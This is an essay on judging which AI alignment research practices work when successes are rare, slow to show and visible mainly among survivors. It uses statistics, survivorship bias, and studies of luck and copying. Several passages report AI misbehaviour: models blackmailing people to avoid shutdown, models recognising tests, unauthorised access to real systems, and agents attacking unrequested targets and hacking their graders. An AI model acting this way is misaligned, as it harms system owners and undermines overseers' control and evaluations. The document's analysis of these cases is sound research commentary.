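# How to tell which alignment research practices work when successes are rare, slow to show and seen only among survivors

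## What has to be inferred, and from what

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) defines alignment more strictly as the technical problem of keeping the goals and behaviour of highly capable systems acceptably compatible with human values, even under attack and in conditions unlike those of training. AI safety is the wider effort to prevent harm from AI, including through company procedures, standards and law.

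Much of the daily work in alignment research looks like ordinary machine learning. On its *Alignment* page, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a team that builds datasets and training environments meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless, then tests whether it stays that way in a broad range of circumstances. Other researchers work on theory or write about systems that nobody has built yet.

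Anyone choosing how to do or fund alignment research has to infer which practices work, because the evidence is poor. Few efforts have clearly succeeded, and results take years to judge. Many of those who failed have also left the field, which makes the practices of those who stayed look more effective than they are.

### Habits, agendas and organisations

Here, a research practice is anything a researcher or funder can choose to do differently. It can be as small as writing down a forecast and returning to it later, which takes almost no effort and can be done on any topic. In an early 2024 talk, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put probabilities on three ways that training might produce a dangerously misaligned model. He returned to them in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He had given a 5–10% chance that pretraining, the stage in which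 a model learns to predict text, would cause a catastrophic problem on its own, and he cut that to 1–5%. His biggest worry, at 20–25%, had been long training by reward on tasks such as running a business. He concluded that the field had not yet really met the conditions behind that worry.

An agenda is a much bigger commitment. It is a line of research with a shared problem and method, pursued over several projects. One example is interpretability, the attempt to read what a model is doing from its internal activity. Another is the study of "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can try out fixes on them. A third is scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI whose work is too hard for a person to check unaided.

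Alignment researchers work in company teams, in nonprofits such as Redwood Research, in university groups, and alone on grants. The form of organisation affects what they can attempt. A company team can change how the next commercial model is trained, which an independent grantee usually can't do.

If an interpretability team at a large company produces something useful, the cause might be the agenda, the team's habits, or the company's computers, and it is easy to credit the wrong one. A funder who concludes that interpretability works and pays a student to do it alone may have copied only the agenda when the other two mattered more.

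### What it means for a practice to work

The causal effect of a practice is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Nobody ever observes the second outcome, which is called the counterfactual.

Suppose a funder notices that researchers who write down their forecasts lead influential projects more often than researchers who don't. To tell whether the forecasts helped, the funder would need to know how the same people would have done in the same years without them, but can only compare them with other people. That comparison is misleading if it is confounded, meaning that a third factor, such as care or experience, makes researchers both more likely to write forecasts and more likely to do good work anyway.

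The funder could also take the outside view, which means judging a case by the record of similar cases and ignoring its own details for a while. The funder would ask how everyone who took up forecasting got on, including those who dropped it or left, rather than how it helped one impressive researcher. This makes the funder less likely to be misled by a good story, but it does not remove confounding. If only talented people take up forecasting, their good results may come from their talent rather than the habit.

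### The chain from a finished project to safe AI

Whether a practice works also depends on the outcome used to judge it. The earliest outcome is a finished project. Later, a journal or conference may accept the paper, other people may find that the technique works for them, and a developer may use it in models released to the public. These are all proxies for the outcome the field exists to achieve, which is safe behaviour by AI more capable than the people overseeing it.

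Evidence on the early links is plentiful. Anyone can count projects and papers, and the field now has its own peer-reviewed venue, Alignment Journal, which pays reviewers and publishes a summary of the reviews with every paper. But acceptance only means that a few reviewers thought the work was sound. Navaie looked at ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the share citing such a check runs up to 27.8%. The test also misses any replication published after the paper itself.

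The evidence that some techniques work, and that they are used in real products, is better than a newcomer might expect. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, describes what the company did about agentic misalignment, in which a model working on a task does something harmful, such as blackmailing a person who might shut it down. The team made some example data, prompts for reinforcement learning (training by reward) and synthetic data for the reward model. Starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the rate of this behaviour fell to essentially zero, and it was still essentially zero when he wrote in January.

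Leike's broader measure is automated auditing. One AI puts the tested model in a tempting scenario and tries to make it misbehave, and another AI judges the transcript. By this measure Anthropic's models improved a lot between May and November 2025, but so did OpenAI's and Google's, and GPT-5.2 scored level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The other companies may have found similar fixes, or something common to all of them, such as better pretraining, may have caused part of the improvement. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these explanations.

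Models may also behave well because they recognise a test. Anthropic found that one dataset was making Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested. It removed the dataset, and the resulting model was both less aware and less misaligned. Leike's best guess is that test awareness plays a fairly minor role, but he says he can't speak for other companies' models.

A drop to near zero after a targeted fix is still decent evidence that the fix worked, but it is much weaker evidence about the practices behind the fix. Leike's figures give no evidence on whether a differently organised team, or one with another agenda, would have found it just as quickly.

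The evidence from the summer of 2026 was less welcome. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for those tests, and a misconfigured test environment gave the models internet access. The company blamed its operational security and two alignment faults, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in its published reports on earlier models.

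*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a worse case at OpenAI, involving the AI company Hugging Face. A swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading their performance. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor, but he adds that similar, less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Evidently a model can score close to zero on one kind of misbehaviour and still often show another.

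The last link can only be inferred. In its *Risk Report* (2026), for example, Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about is "very unlikely" in its current models. It bases this on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the details of how it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. It says that each of these alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them to reach "very unlikely" is reasonable if they don't share a flaw. One possible shared flaw, which the company itself lists, is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

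And that argument concerns today's models. Leike wrote in January that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", because people could read and understand what the models produced. Hubinger said much the same two months earlier. That may be changing, since Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI is now surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". So some direct evidence on the last link should start to arrive, but it will be hard to interpret. Navaie calls alignment an evidence-of-absence problem, in which researchers have to justify the claim that no unacceptable failure will occur. A system that misbehaves only when nobody can catch it would look fine until it had that chance.

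### Why some research is harder to judge

Some kinds of research are much easier to judge than others. In a 2025 essay on whether AI could take over alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorted intellectual work by how easily it can be judged.

The easiest work to judge is what he calls "number go up". There is a crisp quantitative measure, and the evaluator checks whether it moved. His standard example is a language model's error in predicting internet text. Alignment has some of this too, since a team can try to push down the rate at which a model cheats on tasks or flatters its users. (People dispute whether such numbers track what matters.)

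Normal science is harder to evaluate. A biologist reading a colleague's paper asks whether the experiment was well run, what else might explain the result, what the explanation predicts and what to try next. No single number settles those questions, so the reader needs judgement, and competent readers can differ. Carlsmith still thinks humanity has done fairly well at this. He credits experiments, which give researchers a steady supply of results to test their ideas against, and formal methods such as mathematical proof. He says fields do worse where these are weak. Neuroscientists, who have limited access to the brain, and economists, who often can't run controlled experiments, have more trouble settling their arguments. He counts a lot of current alignment research as normal science because it consists of repeatable experiments on models.

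Conceptual research has neither support. People think about an argument, discuss it and come to a view, but they don't get to see afterwards whether they were right. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy and futurism, and he regards the long-running disagreements in such fields as a sign that "thinking about it" is a weak way to evaluate anything. His examples in alignment are overall strategies, accounts of how AI might become dangerous, and early papers on scalable oversight, including a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues for making AI safe through debate.

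That last example shows that the category depends on timing. Better models have since let researchers test some of those ideas, but work is conceptual in Carlsmith's sense if the test comes too late for the person who has to judge it. A funder reading the debate proposal in 2018 had to judge it without such a test.

Carlsmith rightly calls this picture highly simplified, but it has an awkward consequence for the last link in the chain, the safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Carlsmith points out that making a safety case is partly conceptual work, because somebody has to combine many different experiments into one estimate of risk. So even a research agenda made up entirely of good experiments can end in the kind of judgement that people are worst at.

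He also separates judging an output from judging the process that produced it. You can evaluate a string theory textbook by reading it, or by asking who wrote it and how. Evaluating a research practice means judging a process. This is useful because people who know a process is good can give some trust to results they can't check. But to learn that the process is good, somebody must first check many of its results in areas where checking is possible, and then hope that it also works in areas where checking isn't.

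### What counts as progress

Even with perfect causal data on every practice, people in the field would disagree about which ones work, because they disagree about what progress is.

Some see alignment as a fixed problem that is either solved or not. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues present the view of researchers at MIRI, a research organisation that warns of extinction from AI, in *The Problem* (2025). They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. A writer called plex argues in *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) that making Claude friendly is not the same as making it safe to build superintelligence. By that standard, Leike's drop to near zero could count for very little.

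The opposite complaint is that no such solution exists. The essay *why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* compares hoping for one to expecting a single paper titled "The Solution to Geopolitical Stability". If that is right, a funder who waits for a solution before crediting any practice will never credit one.

Other people want scientific understanding. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published a long essay on how hard it is to keep increasingly capable AI aligned (Pachocki 2026, in *An Alien Mind*). 华尔街见闻's Chinese news report on the essay, *RSI真的来了！OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智，全人类都要刹车了*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as clearly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the same report, OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how intelligence generalises and does not expect one soon without help from stronger AI. That is a good year judged by behaviour, but a much less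 impressive one judged by understanding.

People who judge by the behaviour of current models were the most optimistic, at least early in 2026. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job in December 2025 because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

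These statements came before the summer's incidents, and the mood later in 2026 was different. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel interviews Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the now standard method of training models on people's judgements of their outputs. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that better graders and fixes for cheating will help for the next few model generations, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting humans control superintelligence.

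Amodei remains more hopeful, arguing that the right choices by developers and governments can make the risks very small. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and complains, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems in practice for today's systems. They disagree about how far this success carries over to much more capable ones.

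Leike and Hubinger work at the same company, and they could still judge the same project differently. Both think that current models are fairly well aligned, and both say that the hard part is still to come. Leike is encouraged because he thinks the job is to build an AI researcher about as good as a human one, trust it, and let it work on superintelligence. Hubinger also wants automated researchers, but he argues that people must work on the hard problems themselves now, since otherwise they won't know what they are automating or be able to tell how well it is doing. A project that improves today's models but teaches nobody anything about overseeing stronger ones would look like a success under Leike's plan and a distraction under Hubinger's.

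## The arithmetic of rare, delayed and filtered successes

If Leike and Hubinger settled their differences and the whole field agreed on what a successful project looks like, finding out which practices lead to success would still be hard even in the best case, mostly because of arithmetic.

### How many projects a fair test would take

In the best case, a funder tosses a coin to decide which projects will use some practice, such as writing down a forecast before each experiment. Every project finishes and can be labelled a success or a failure. Suppose 2% succeed without the practice and 4% succeed with it. These rates are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. A practice that doubles the chance of success would be well worth discovering.

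The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of projects the funder needs in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a practice with no effect would produce a false alarm one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the funder would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. With 2% and 4%, the formula becomes 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0004, which is about 1,140 projects per group, or 2,280 in all.

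That is a lot for this field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical AI safety. If each of them finished one project a year and let a coin toss decide how they worked, the experiment would occupy the entire field for almost four years. The count is rough, because McAleese made an intuitive guess for each organisation after looking at team pages, LinkedIn and published work. One commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had gone up since an earlier version, and suggested that the current one might be too low by 50–100%. In that case the experiment would take two years or a bit more, which is still impractical.

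Rare outcomes are what make the test so expensive:

| Success rate without the practice | Success rate with it | Projects needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | about 3,820 |
| 2% | 4% | about 1,140 |
| 2% | 10% | about 130 |
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |

A funder could therefore test for a doubling in the rate of a common outcome, such as finishing a project, with a few dozen projects per group. Testing for a doubling in the rate of a rare success takes more than ten times as many.

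With the same success rates of 2% and 4% but 100 projects per group, still a large study for alignment, the funder should expect two successes in one group and four in the other. But about one time in seven, the better practice would have fewer successes than the worse one, and about one time in eight they would tie. If the ordinary group had its expected two successes, the other group would need nine for the difference to pass the usual significance test. So a significant benefit in a small study will probably be an overestimate. In this example, the measured gain would be more than fourfold when the true gain is a doubling.

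Amstat News (2026), the magazine of the American Statistical Association, points out that a well-designed medical trial can look like a failure because its sample was small, while a weaker analysis can look like a success through chance or bias. People who judge design and analysis decisions only by their results will therefore reward some bad ones.

Counting successes also treats them as equally valuable, when their value may differ greatly. Daniel and Todd's *How much does performance differ between people?* reports that the top 0.5% of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for more than two thirds of the total market value. If the value of alignment projects were as unequal, a random batch of 100 would have a 61% chance of containing none of the top 0.5%. A difference in average value between two such batches would then mostly reflect which one happened to include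 a top project.

### Why risky practices look good among survivors

More data would fix all of that, but it wouldn't correct survivorship bias, because adding more survivors to a sample of survivors only makes the biased estimate more precise.

The classic treatment is a business research paper, *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003). Organisations learn by watching others, but they can only watch those that still exist, and books and the business press concentrate on the most successful of these. Denrell showed that in such a sample, a risky practice can seem to improve performance even if it is unrelated to performance among all the organisations that tried it.

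Suppose two practices both have results that average 0. The results of each follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 for the cautious practice and 2 for the risky one. Suppose also that nobody sees the results below 0, because people don't write up the projects that went badly and some of them leave to do something else. Half the results of each practice remain, and their average is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. The visible results therefore average about 0.8 for the cautious practice and 1.6 for the risky one, so the risky practice looks twice as good even though the two have the same true average.

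Even if the risky practice really averages −0.5, its visible results average about 1.4, well above the cautious practice's 0.8. The only clue is that 60% of its results are missing instead of 50%. To notice that, somebody would have to know how many people tried each practice, and a list of survivors doesn't include that number.

Denrell argued that the same bias makes practices look better than they are when they are based on little information or concentrate resources on one bet instead of spreading them. This could happen in alignment, where researchers who spent many years on a single agenda are likely to be common among the famous because those whose agenda went nowhere did not become famous.

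Krakovsky (2004), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes how Denrell got the idea. At a seminar on people who had founded several companies, the presenter said these founders were unusually persistent and could win support from sceptics. It occurred to Denrell that you need the same qualities to fail spectacularly. A bad idea costs far more if its owner refuses to give up and can talk other people into paying for it.

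Krakovsky also notes that companies with a failing strategy either go out of business or change their approach, and either way information about the strategy becomes scarce. Alignment researchers probably change their approach at least as often as they leave the field. If a researcher drops one agenda after a bad year and does well on another, they will later count as a success for the new agenda, and their failure will be missing from the old agenda's record.

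This analysis judges practices by their average result, but a research field may depend mostly on its few best results. The risky practice with an average of 0 gives a result above 3 about 7% of the time, while the cautious one does so about 0.1% of the time. If failures waste only money and time, a funder with a hundred grants should prefer the risky practice, and the survivors' impression would be right, though for the wrong reason. A researcher with only one career might still choose differently. Some alignment failures also do more harm than wasting money and time, for example if a developer trusts a safety technique that doesn't work.

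Even then, the top performers are a poor guide to how good a practice is on average. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March, in which many firms compete for first place. As the number of competitors grows, a firm's average performance matters less, and the winner is probably whichever firm had the most variable results. Similarly, if the risky practice in the example above had its average lowered to −0.5, it would still produce about thirty times as many results above 3 as the cautious one.

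### Luck and talent at the very top

The most successful researchers may have been lucky, but they are still the best people to copy if they are also better than everyone else on average. Liu and Tsay agree that copying them often makes sense. But in a model that Denrell and Chengwei Liu built in 2012, the most successful people are not the ablest.

In their model, results depend on ability and on how strongly early success leads to more success, as when people cite a paper because others have already cited it. The strength of this feedback varies more than ability does, so, as Denrell explains on his research page, extreme performance is a sign of strong rich-get-richer dynamics.

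In a simplified example with invented numbers, ability has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Nine researchers in ten work on quiet topics, where luck raises or lowers results with a standard deviation of 0.5. The tenth works on a fashionable topic where attention snowballs, so luck has a standard deviation of 3. On a quiet topic, a result of y implies an expected ability of 0.8y, because ability causes most of the variation. On a fashionable topic, the same result implies only 0.1y.

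Now suppose we know that a researcher's result is 2 but don't know the topic. The topic is probably a quiet one, and the researcher's expected ability is about 1.4. A researcher with a result of 6 almost certainly works on a fashionable topic and has an expected ability of only 0.6. That is still above average, but you would learn more by copying the researcher with the result of 2.

Pop music seems to work like this. Liu and Tsay cite an analysis of 8,297 acts in the US Billboard 100 from 1980 to 2008. Acts that reached the Top 20 could expect their next single to peak between 40 and 45, on average. Acts that had reached positions 22 to 30 had the best predicted follow-up.

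The reversal can also happen below the top tier, so it doesn't support a general rule of copying the second tier. Liu and Tsay surveyed management and psychology academics about which papers had been influential. Among moderately highly cited papers, especially in management, more citations could go with fewer votes for impact. The survey was exploratory, but it is consistent with the reversal depending on how strongly success leads to further success at each level. The strength of that effect in alignment research is unknown.

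Repeated selection causes another problem, because each round removes the least able candidates and leaves people who are good but very similar, so luck decides most of what happens to them next. March tested this idea in 1977 on the careers of school superintendents in Wisconsin. Liu and Tsay report that the chances of promotion or dismissal did not vary between superintendents, as you would expect if differences in ability hardly mattered any more. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) showed that with more selection, the average skill of survivors may first rise and then fall. This can happen if luck has a long tail, so that a few people get enormous boosts and are the ones left at the end.

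Evidence from scientific careers suggests that success is not all luck. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. They measured each paper by its citations after ten years and found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire.

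Sinatra and colleagues first tried to explain this with luck alone. If every paper is a ticket in the same lottery, the only difference between two physicists is how many tickets they hold. That failed, because the physicists' best papers did not depend on productivity in the way a lottery would imply, and because people whose other papers did well also tended to have better top papers. So they gave each physicist a personal multiplier, Q, which stays the same throughout a career:

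citations after ten years = Q × p

The other factor, p, is the luck of the particular project, and everyone draws it from the same distribution. On a logarithmic scale, p has a variance of 0.93 and Q has a variance of 0.21, so luck accounts for 0.93 ÷ (0.93 + 0.21), or about 82%, of the variation between single papers. Luck tends to cancel out over many papers, but Q doesn't. If you compare physicists by their average over five papers, Q accounts for slightly more than half of the variation, and over 20 papers, about 82%.

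Sinatra and colleagues estimate that they can measure Q with an error below 10% after 20 papers. (A plain standard error calculated from their variances is about 22%, so they may be defining the error differently.) They also used physicists' first 20 papers to forecast each physicist's h-index, a combined measure of papers and citations, after 40 papers. For 71% of the physicists, the actual h-index was within two standard deviations of the forecast. That share would be about 95% if the forecast errors followed a bell curve of the width the model implies, so real careers are less predictable than the model suggests.

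Q makes it harder to judge practices because it is a confounder that lasts a whole career. If high-Q people happen to like a certain habit, the habit will look good in paper after paper, and collecting more papers by the same people won't remove the bias.

Q also stays steady. Sinatra and colleagues compared the first and second halves of 823 careers, and for 95% of them Q changed no more than chance would produce. Many of these people presumably changed how they worked over the decades, so perhaps the habits that matter form early, or changing them does little for citations. Sinatra and colleagues don't know what Q consists of, but they list education, institution and publication habits among the possible influences. So Q can't be read simply as talent, and some of it may come from research practices.

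They acknowledge that their sample has a survivorship problem too, because it excludes people who left physics early. They also warn that early success may attract the resources that lead to later success, which studies of near-miss grant applicants can examine more directly. Their method would be hard to use on alignment, where hardly anyone has 20 papers that are at least ten years old.

### Habits that failures share

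According to Krakovsky, Denrell tells his students that all successful executives brush their teeth. Nobody would credit brushing for their success, because everyone knows that unsuccessful executives brush their teeth too. With less familiar habits, people forget to check whether unsuccessful executives share them. When Denrell asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had looked at failures, they said they hadn't, because they were interested in success.

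The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a habit counts as evidence for or against success. It is the share of successes that have the habit divided by the share of failures that have it. For tooth-brushing the ratio is about 1, so the habit is no evidence either way.

Suppose 90% of successful alignment projects had weekly meetings with a mentor, and so did 85% of failed ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.85, or 1.06. Multiplying the odds of success before you knew about the meetings by this ratio gives the updated odds. If a project had a 2% chance of success, or odds of 1 to 49, learning that it has weekly meetings raises the odds to about 1 to 46, or a 2.1% chance. Weekly meetings could still easily end up in advice from successful researchers, because most of their projects had them.

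If only 30% of failed projects had held the meetings, the ratio would be 3 and the chance would rise from 2% to almost 6%. Only the failures differ between the two cases, so a study of successes alone can't distinguish them.

The absence of a common habit can be slightly more informative. In the 90% and 85% example, 10% of successes and 15% of failures had no meetings, so a project without them has a 1.3% chance of success, compared with 2.1% for a project with them. That increase would be worthwhile if the meetings caused it, but it would be hard to show that the difference exists. By the same sample-size formula, distinguishing 90% from 85% takes about 680 successes and 680 failures. At a 2% success rate, producing that many successes would take 34,000 projects.

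### Results that have not arrived yet

Growth makes the shortage of evidence worse. If a field doubles every d years and results take L years to judge, the share of its present members who joined early enough for anyone to judge them is

2^(−L/d)

If the field doubles every two years and work takes six years to judge, the field has doubled three times since the newest work that can be judged was done. The share of today's researchers who were in the field then is 2^(−3), or one in eight. In a field of 600, that is 75 people. If each of them did one project back then, a 2% success rate would give the whole field one or two successes to learn from. The real share will be lower if some early members have left.

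A two-year doubling time may be too short. McAleese estimated that the number of technical researchers grows by 21% a year, or doubles about every 3.6 years. With a six-year wait, roughly a third of the field would be old enough to judge. But McAleese assumed that each organisation had always been its present size, and so counted Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers from 2010, when the company was founded. McAleese admits that this makes the early numbers too high, which makes growth look slower than it was. McAleese's separate estimates of 300 researchers in 2022 and 600 in 2025 imply doubling in three years, in which case a quarter of the field would be old enough to judge.

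Delay also makes agendas that give results quickly look more successful. Suppose researchers on two agendas are equally likely to succeed and both agendas double in size every two years, but work on one takes two years to judge and work on the other takes six. Half of the researchers on the quick agenda have been there long enough to have results, compared with one in eight on the slow agenda. The quick agenda will therefore appear to have four times as many successes per researcher.

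### Alice, Bob and the problems people keep working on

Researchers and the people who pay them respond to these early signs of success. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) claims that this has pulled most of the field towards easy problems. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who favours theoretical work, compares his colleagues to the drunk in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that's where he can see.

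He begins his explanation with two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when the sensors people rely on have been tampered with. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AIs argue with each other to help a human judge. He gets some small but tangible results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

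This filtering doesn't require anyone to be foolish or dishonest. Suppose 100 people start on a hard problem and 60% of those remaining give up each year, while 100 others start on an easy one and only 10% of those remaining give up each year. After three years, about 6 people are left on the hard problem and 73 on the easy one. Those numbers would be the same whether the hard problem was ten times as important as the easy one or pointless. So an agenda's popularity is weak evidence that it is worth pursuing. It isn't evidence against the agenda either, and Wentworth says that under his model the easy things could turn out to be the right ones.

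Denrell describes work with Gaël Le Mens in which even rational decision-makers come to favour options that give good results at first and get worse with practice. A research agenda that gives a newcomer a publishable result in three months, and little after that, would be such an option.

Wentworth thinks something similar happens inside companies. He imagines the head of an AI lab who wants to win the race to build advanced AI and also needs a safety strategy. One expert says safety is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Another expert has a theory that, if read loosely, permits racing. The lab adopts the second expert's theory, regardless of which expert is right.

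Wentworth also offers a psychological explanation, in which a third newcomer, Carol, glimpses the real difficulty, sees no way to start, turns to something easier, and only then finds a reason for doing so. This is much more speculative, because it relies on his guesses about what other people are thinking, and he admits that those people would find it unfair. He doesn't try to prove that most of the field is working on the wrong things, and refers readers to other essays for that. Without that premise, the story of Alice and Bob explains how a field could go wrong but gives no reason to think that alignment research has.

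In one of several good replies, a reviewer on the forum where the essay appeared argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation. If a hard problem is worth 100 units and you have a 1% chance of solving it, your expected gain is 1. If an easier one is worth 5 and you have a 40% chance, your expected gain is 2, so Alice and Bob should both work on the easier one. This defence depends on the easier problem being worth 5. The selection process would keep Bob working just as reliably if his problem were worth nothing, so somebody still has to estimate its value in some way other than counting his results.

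The same reviewer repeated a point by the researcher Leo Gao that in many fields most work is poor, often predictably so, and a few people do good work anyway. Expecting alignment to be different sets a very high standard. I think this makes Wentworth's complaint about the average project much less damning, but it doesn't help a funder recognise good projects.

The reviewer also says that Wentworth gets several checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Wentworth blames recruitment through university clubs, which he says brings in fairly ordinary science students, and he wants people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist. If he is wrong about who the newcomers are, the case for replacing them is much weaker. The Alice and Bob example is unaffected, since the arithmetic of who stays and who leaves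 is the same for physicists.

Another reviewer found much of the essay insightful but objected to the idea that alignment researchers should all work on one given problem. The reviewer thought people with well-developed research taste can do great work by following their curiosity. This is the same old disagreement about what counts as progress, and it affects how you read Alice's story. Her few months look wasted if the aim was a solution, but less so if she learned why the problem is hard.

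When results are this slow, people often have to rely on the opinions of respected researchers instead. But people earn respect partly by doing work that those same researchers already consider good, so a mistaken standard could persist for years. In Denrell and Liu's model, this kind of feedback also puts lucky people at the top. Assessors could weaken the feedback by comparing how well proposals deal with each possible safety problem before learning who wrote them.

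## Imitating successful researchers

Few people can wait for thousands of projects to finish before deciding how to do research, so most copy someone who has done well. Denrell's models show that this can go badly wrong. But there is a respectable argument for copying successful people, even when nobody knows why they succeeded.

### Why copying everything can beat guessing

Suppose a successful researcher has ten unusual habits. One of them caused the success and would bring 20 units of benefit to anyone who adopted it, while the effort of keeping up any habit takes away 1 unit. A newcomer who picks one habit at random can expect a net gain of 20 ÷ 10 − 1 = 1 unit, compared with 20 − 10 = 10 units from copying all ten. The gap is wider if two of the habits work only in combination, because then either one alone brings no benefit.

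This assumes that the habits caused the success at all. If the chance of that is q, copying all ten is worth 20q − 10 on average, so it is worthwhile only when q is above one half. If the cause was luck, talent or a rich employer, the copier puts effort into ten habits and gets no benefit.

*The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) argues that natural selection favoured people who copied the most successful individuals around them, and that people defer to those individuals partly to get close enough to learn from them. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) reviews the theory and repeats its example of a good hunter, whose success might come from his bow, his aim, his tracking or a good night's sleep. A learner who can't tell which of these matters copies them all, and may also copy something useless, such as wearing a magic charm. If learners can't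 tell who hunts well, they can use other people's admiration as a guide.

Copying admired people works only if they are more skilled, and the evidence for that is mixed. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, the hunters with the best reputations did better in an archery contest, could pull a heavier bow and knew more about animal calls, though their eyesight was no better. Among the Tsimane in Bolivia, one study found no link between a man's prestige and his knowledge of medicinal plants, but it measured prestige by asking people who was important, and they mostly named office-holders. Jiménez and Mesoudi conclude that it is hard to say whether prestige and skill are correlated.

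People also keep using prestige when they have better information. In one experiment, players designed virtual arrowheads and could see how long other players had looked at each design. In the final round, they could also see the designs' scores. They relied on viewing time and scores about equally, although viewing time was unrelated to how well a design performed. An alignment researcher who weighs a paper's fame as heavily as its results would be making the same mistake.

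### A tournament and a wheel

Rendell and colleagues ran a computer tournament for *Why Copy Others?* (2010), with a €10,000 first prize, to find out when copying is useful. Each of the 104 entries was a set of rules for simulated agents. The agents had 100 possible behaviours. A few brought much larger rewards than the rest, and the rewards changed from time to time. In each round an agent could try out a new behaviour at random, observe another agent, or use a behaviour it already knew, and only using a known behaviour brought a reward.

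Most theory at the time predicted that a mixture of copying and trial and error would do best. The winning entry learned almost entirely by copying. When the organisers rewrote it to learn only by trial and error, it came last among the finalists. Copying did better even though 53% of all attempts to copy in the first stage taught the agent nothing new, mostly because it already knew what it saw.

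Copying won because agents that knew several behaviours used the best one, so that was the one others saw. The rewards followed an exponential distribution, so if the average reward is 1, the better of two behaviours picked at random is worth 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 on average, and the best of five is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.3. When the organisers changed the simulation so that agents no longer favoured their best behaviour, copiers did badly.

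So it makes sense to copy a habit that a researcher kept after trying several alternatives, and much less sense to copy one they have always had. The tournament is no evidence for copying famous people, because the agents couldn't recognise one another.

The tournament also showed that copying can hurt the group. The better an entry did, the lower the average reward tended to be when everyone in a population used it, since somebody has to discover new behaviours. Economic models include a similar free-rider problem, in which people explore too little because they can wait for others to do it. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* reports that experiments give mixed support to that prediction. In alignment, free-riding would mean that many people join whichever agenda looks best and very few start new ones.

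The best-known evidence that copying can work without understanding comes from an experiment in which 70 French students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track by moving a weight on each of its four spokes. The students were split into 14 chains of five. Each had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain could see the previous person's last two designs and their speeds. *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) later used the same wheel to study how people pass on explanations.

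The average speed on the last attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first person in a chain to about 146 for the fifth, close to the maximum possible of about 154. The students' understanding of the wheel did not improve. When asked to predict which of two wheels would win, in ten different pairs, the first people in the chains averaged 4.6 correct answers and the last averaged 4.5.

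There is some dispute about how far this goes. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution of technology* reports that another study with the same kind of task found that understanding did help people improve the design. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024) argues that the wheel experiments probably reveal more about Western, educated people than about how our ancestors learned to hunt. That objection matters less here, since most alignment researchers are educated people who work at computers.

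### What copying needs in order to work

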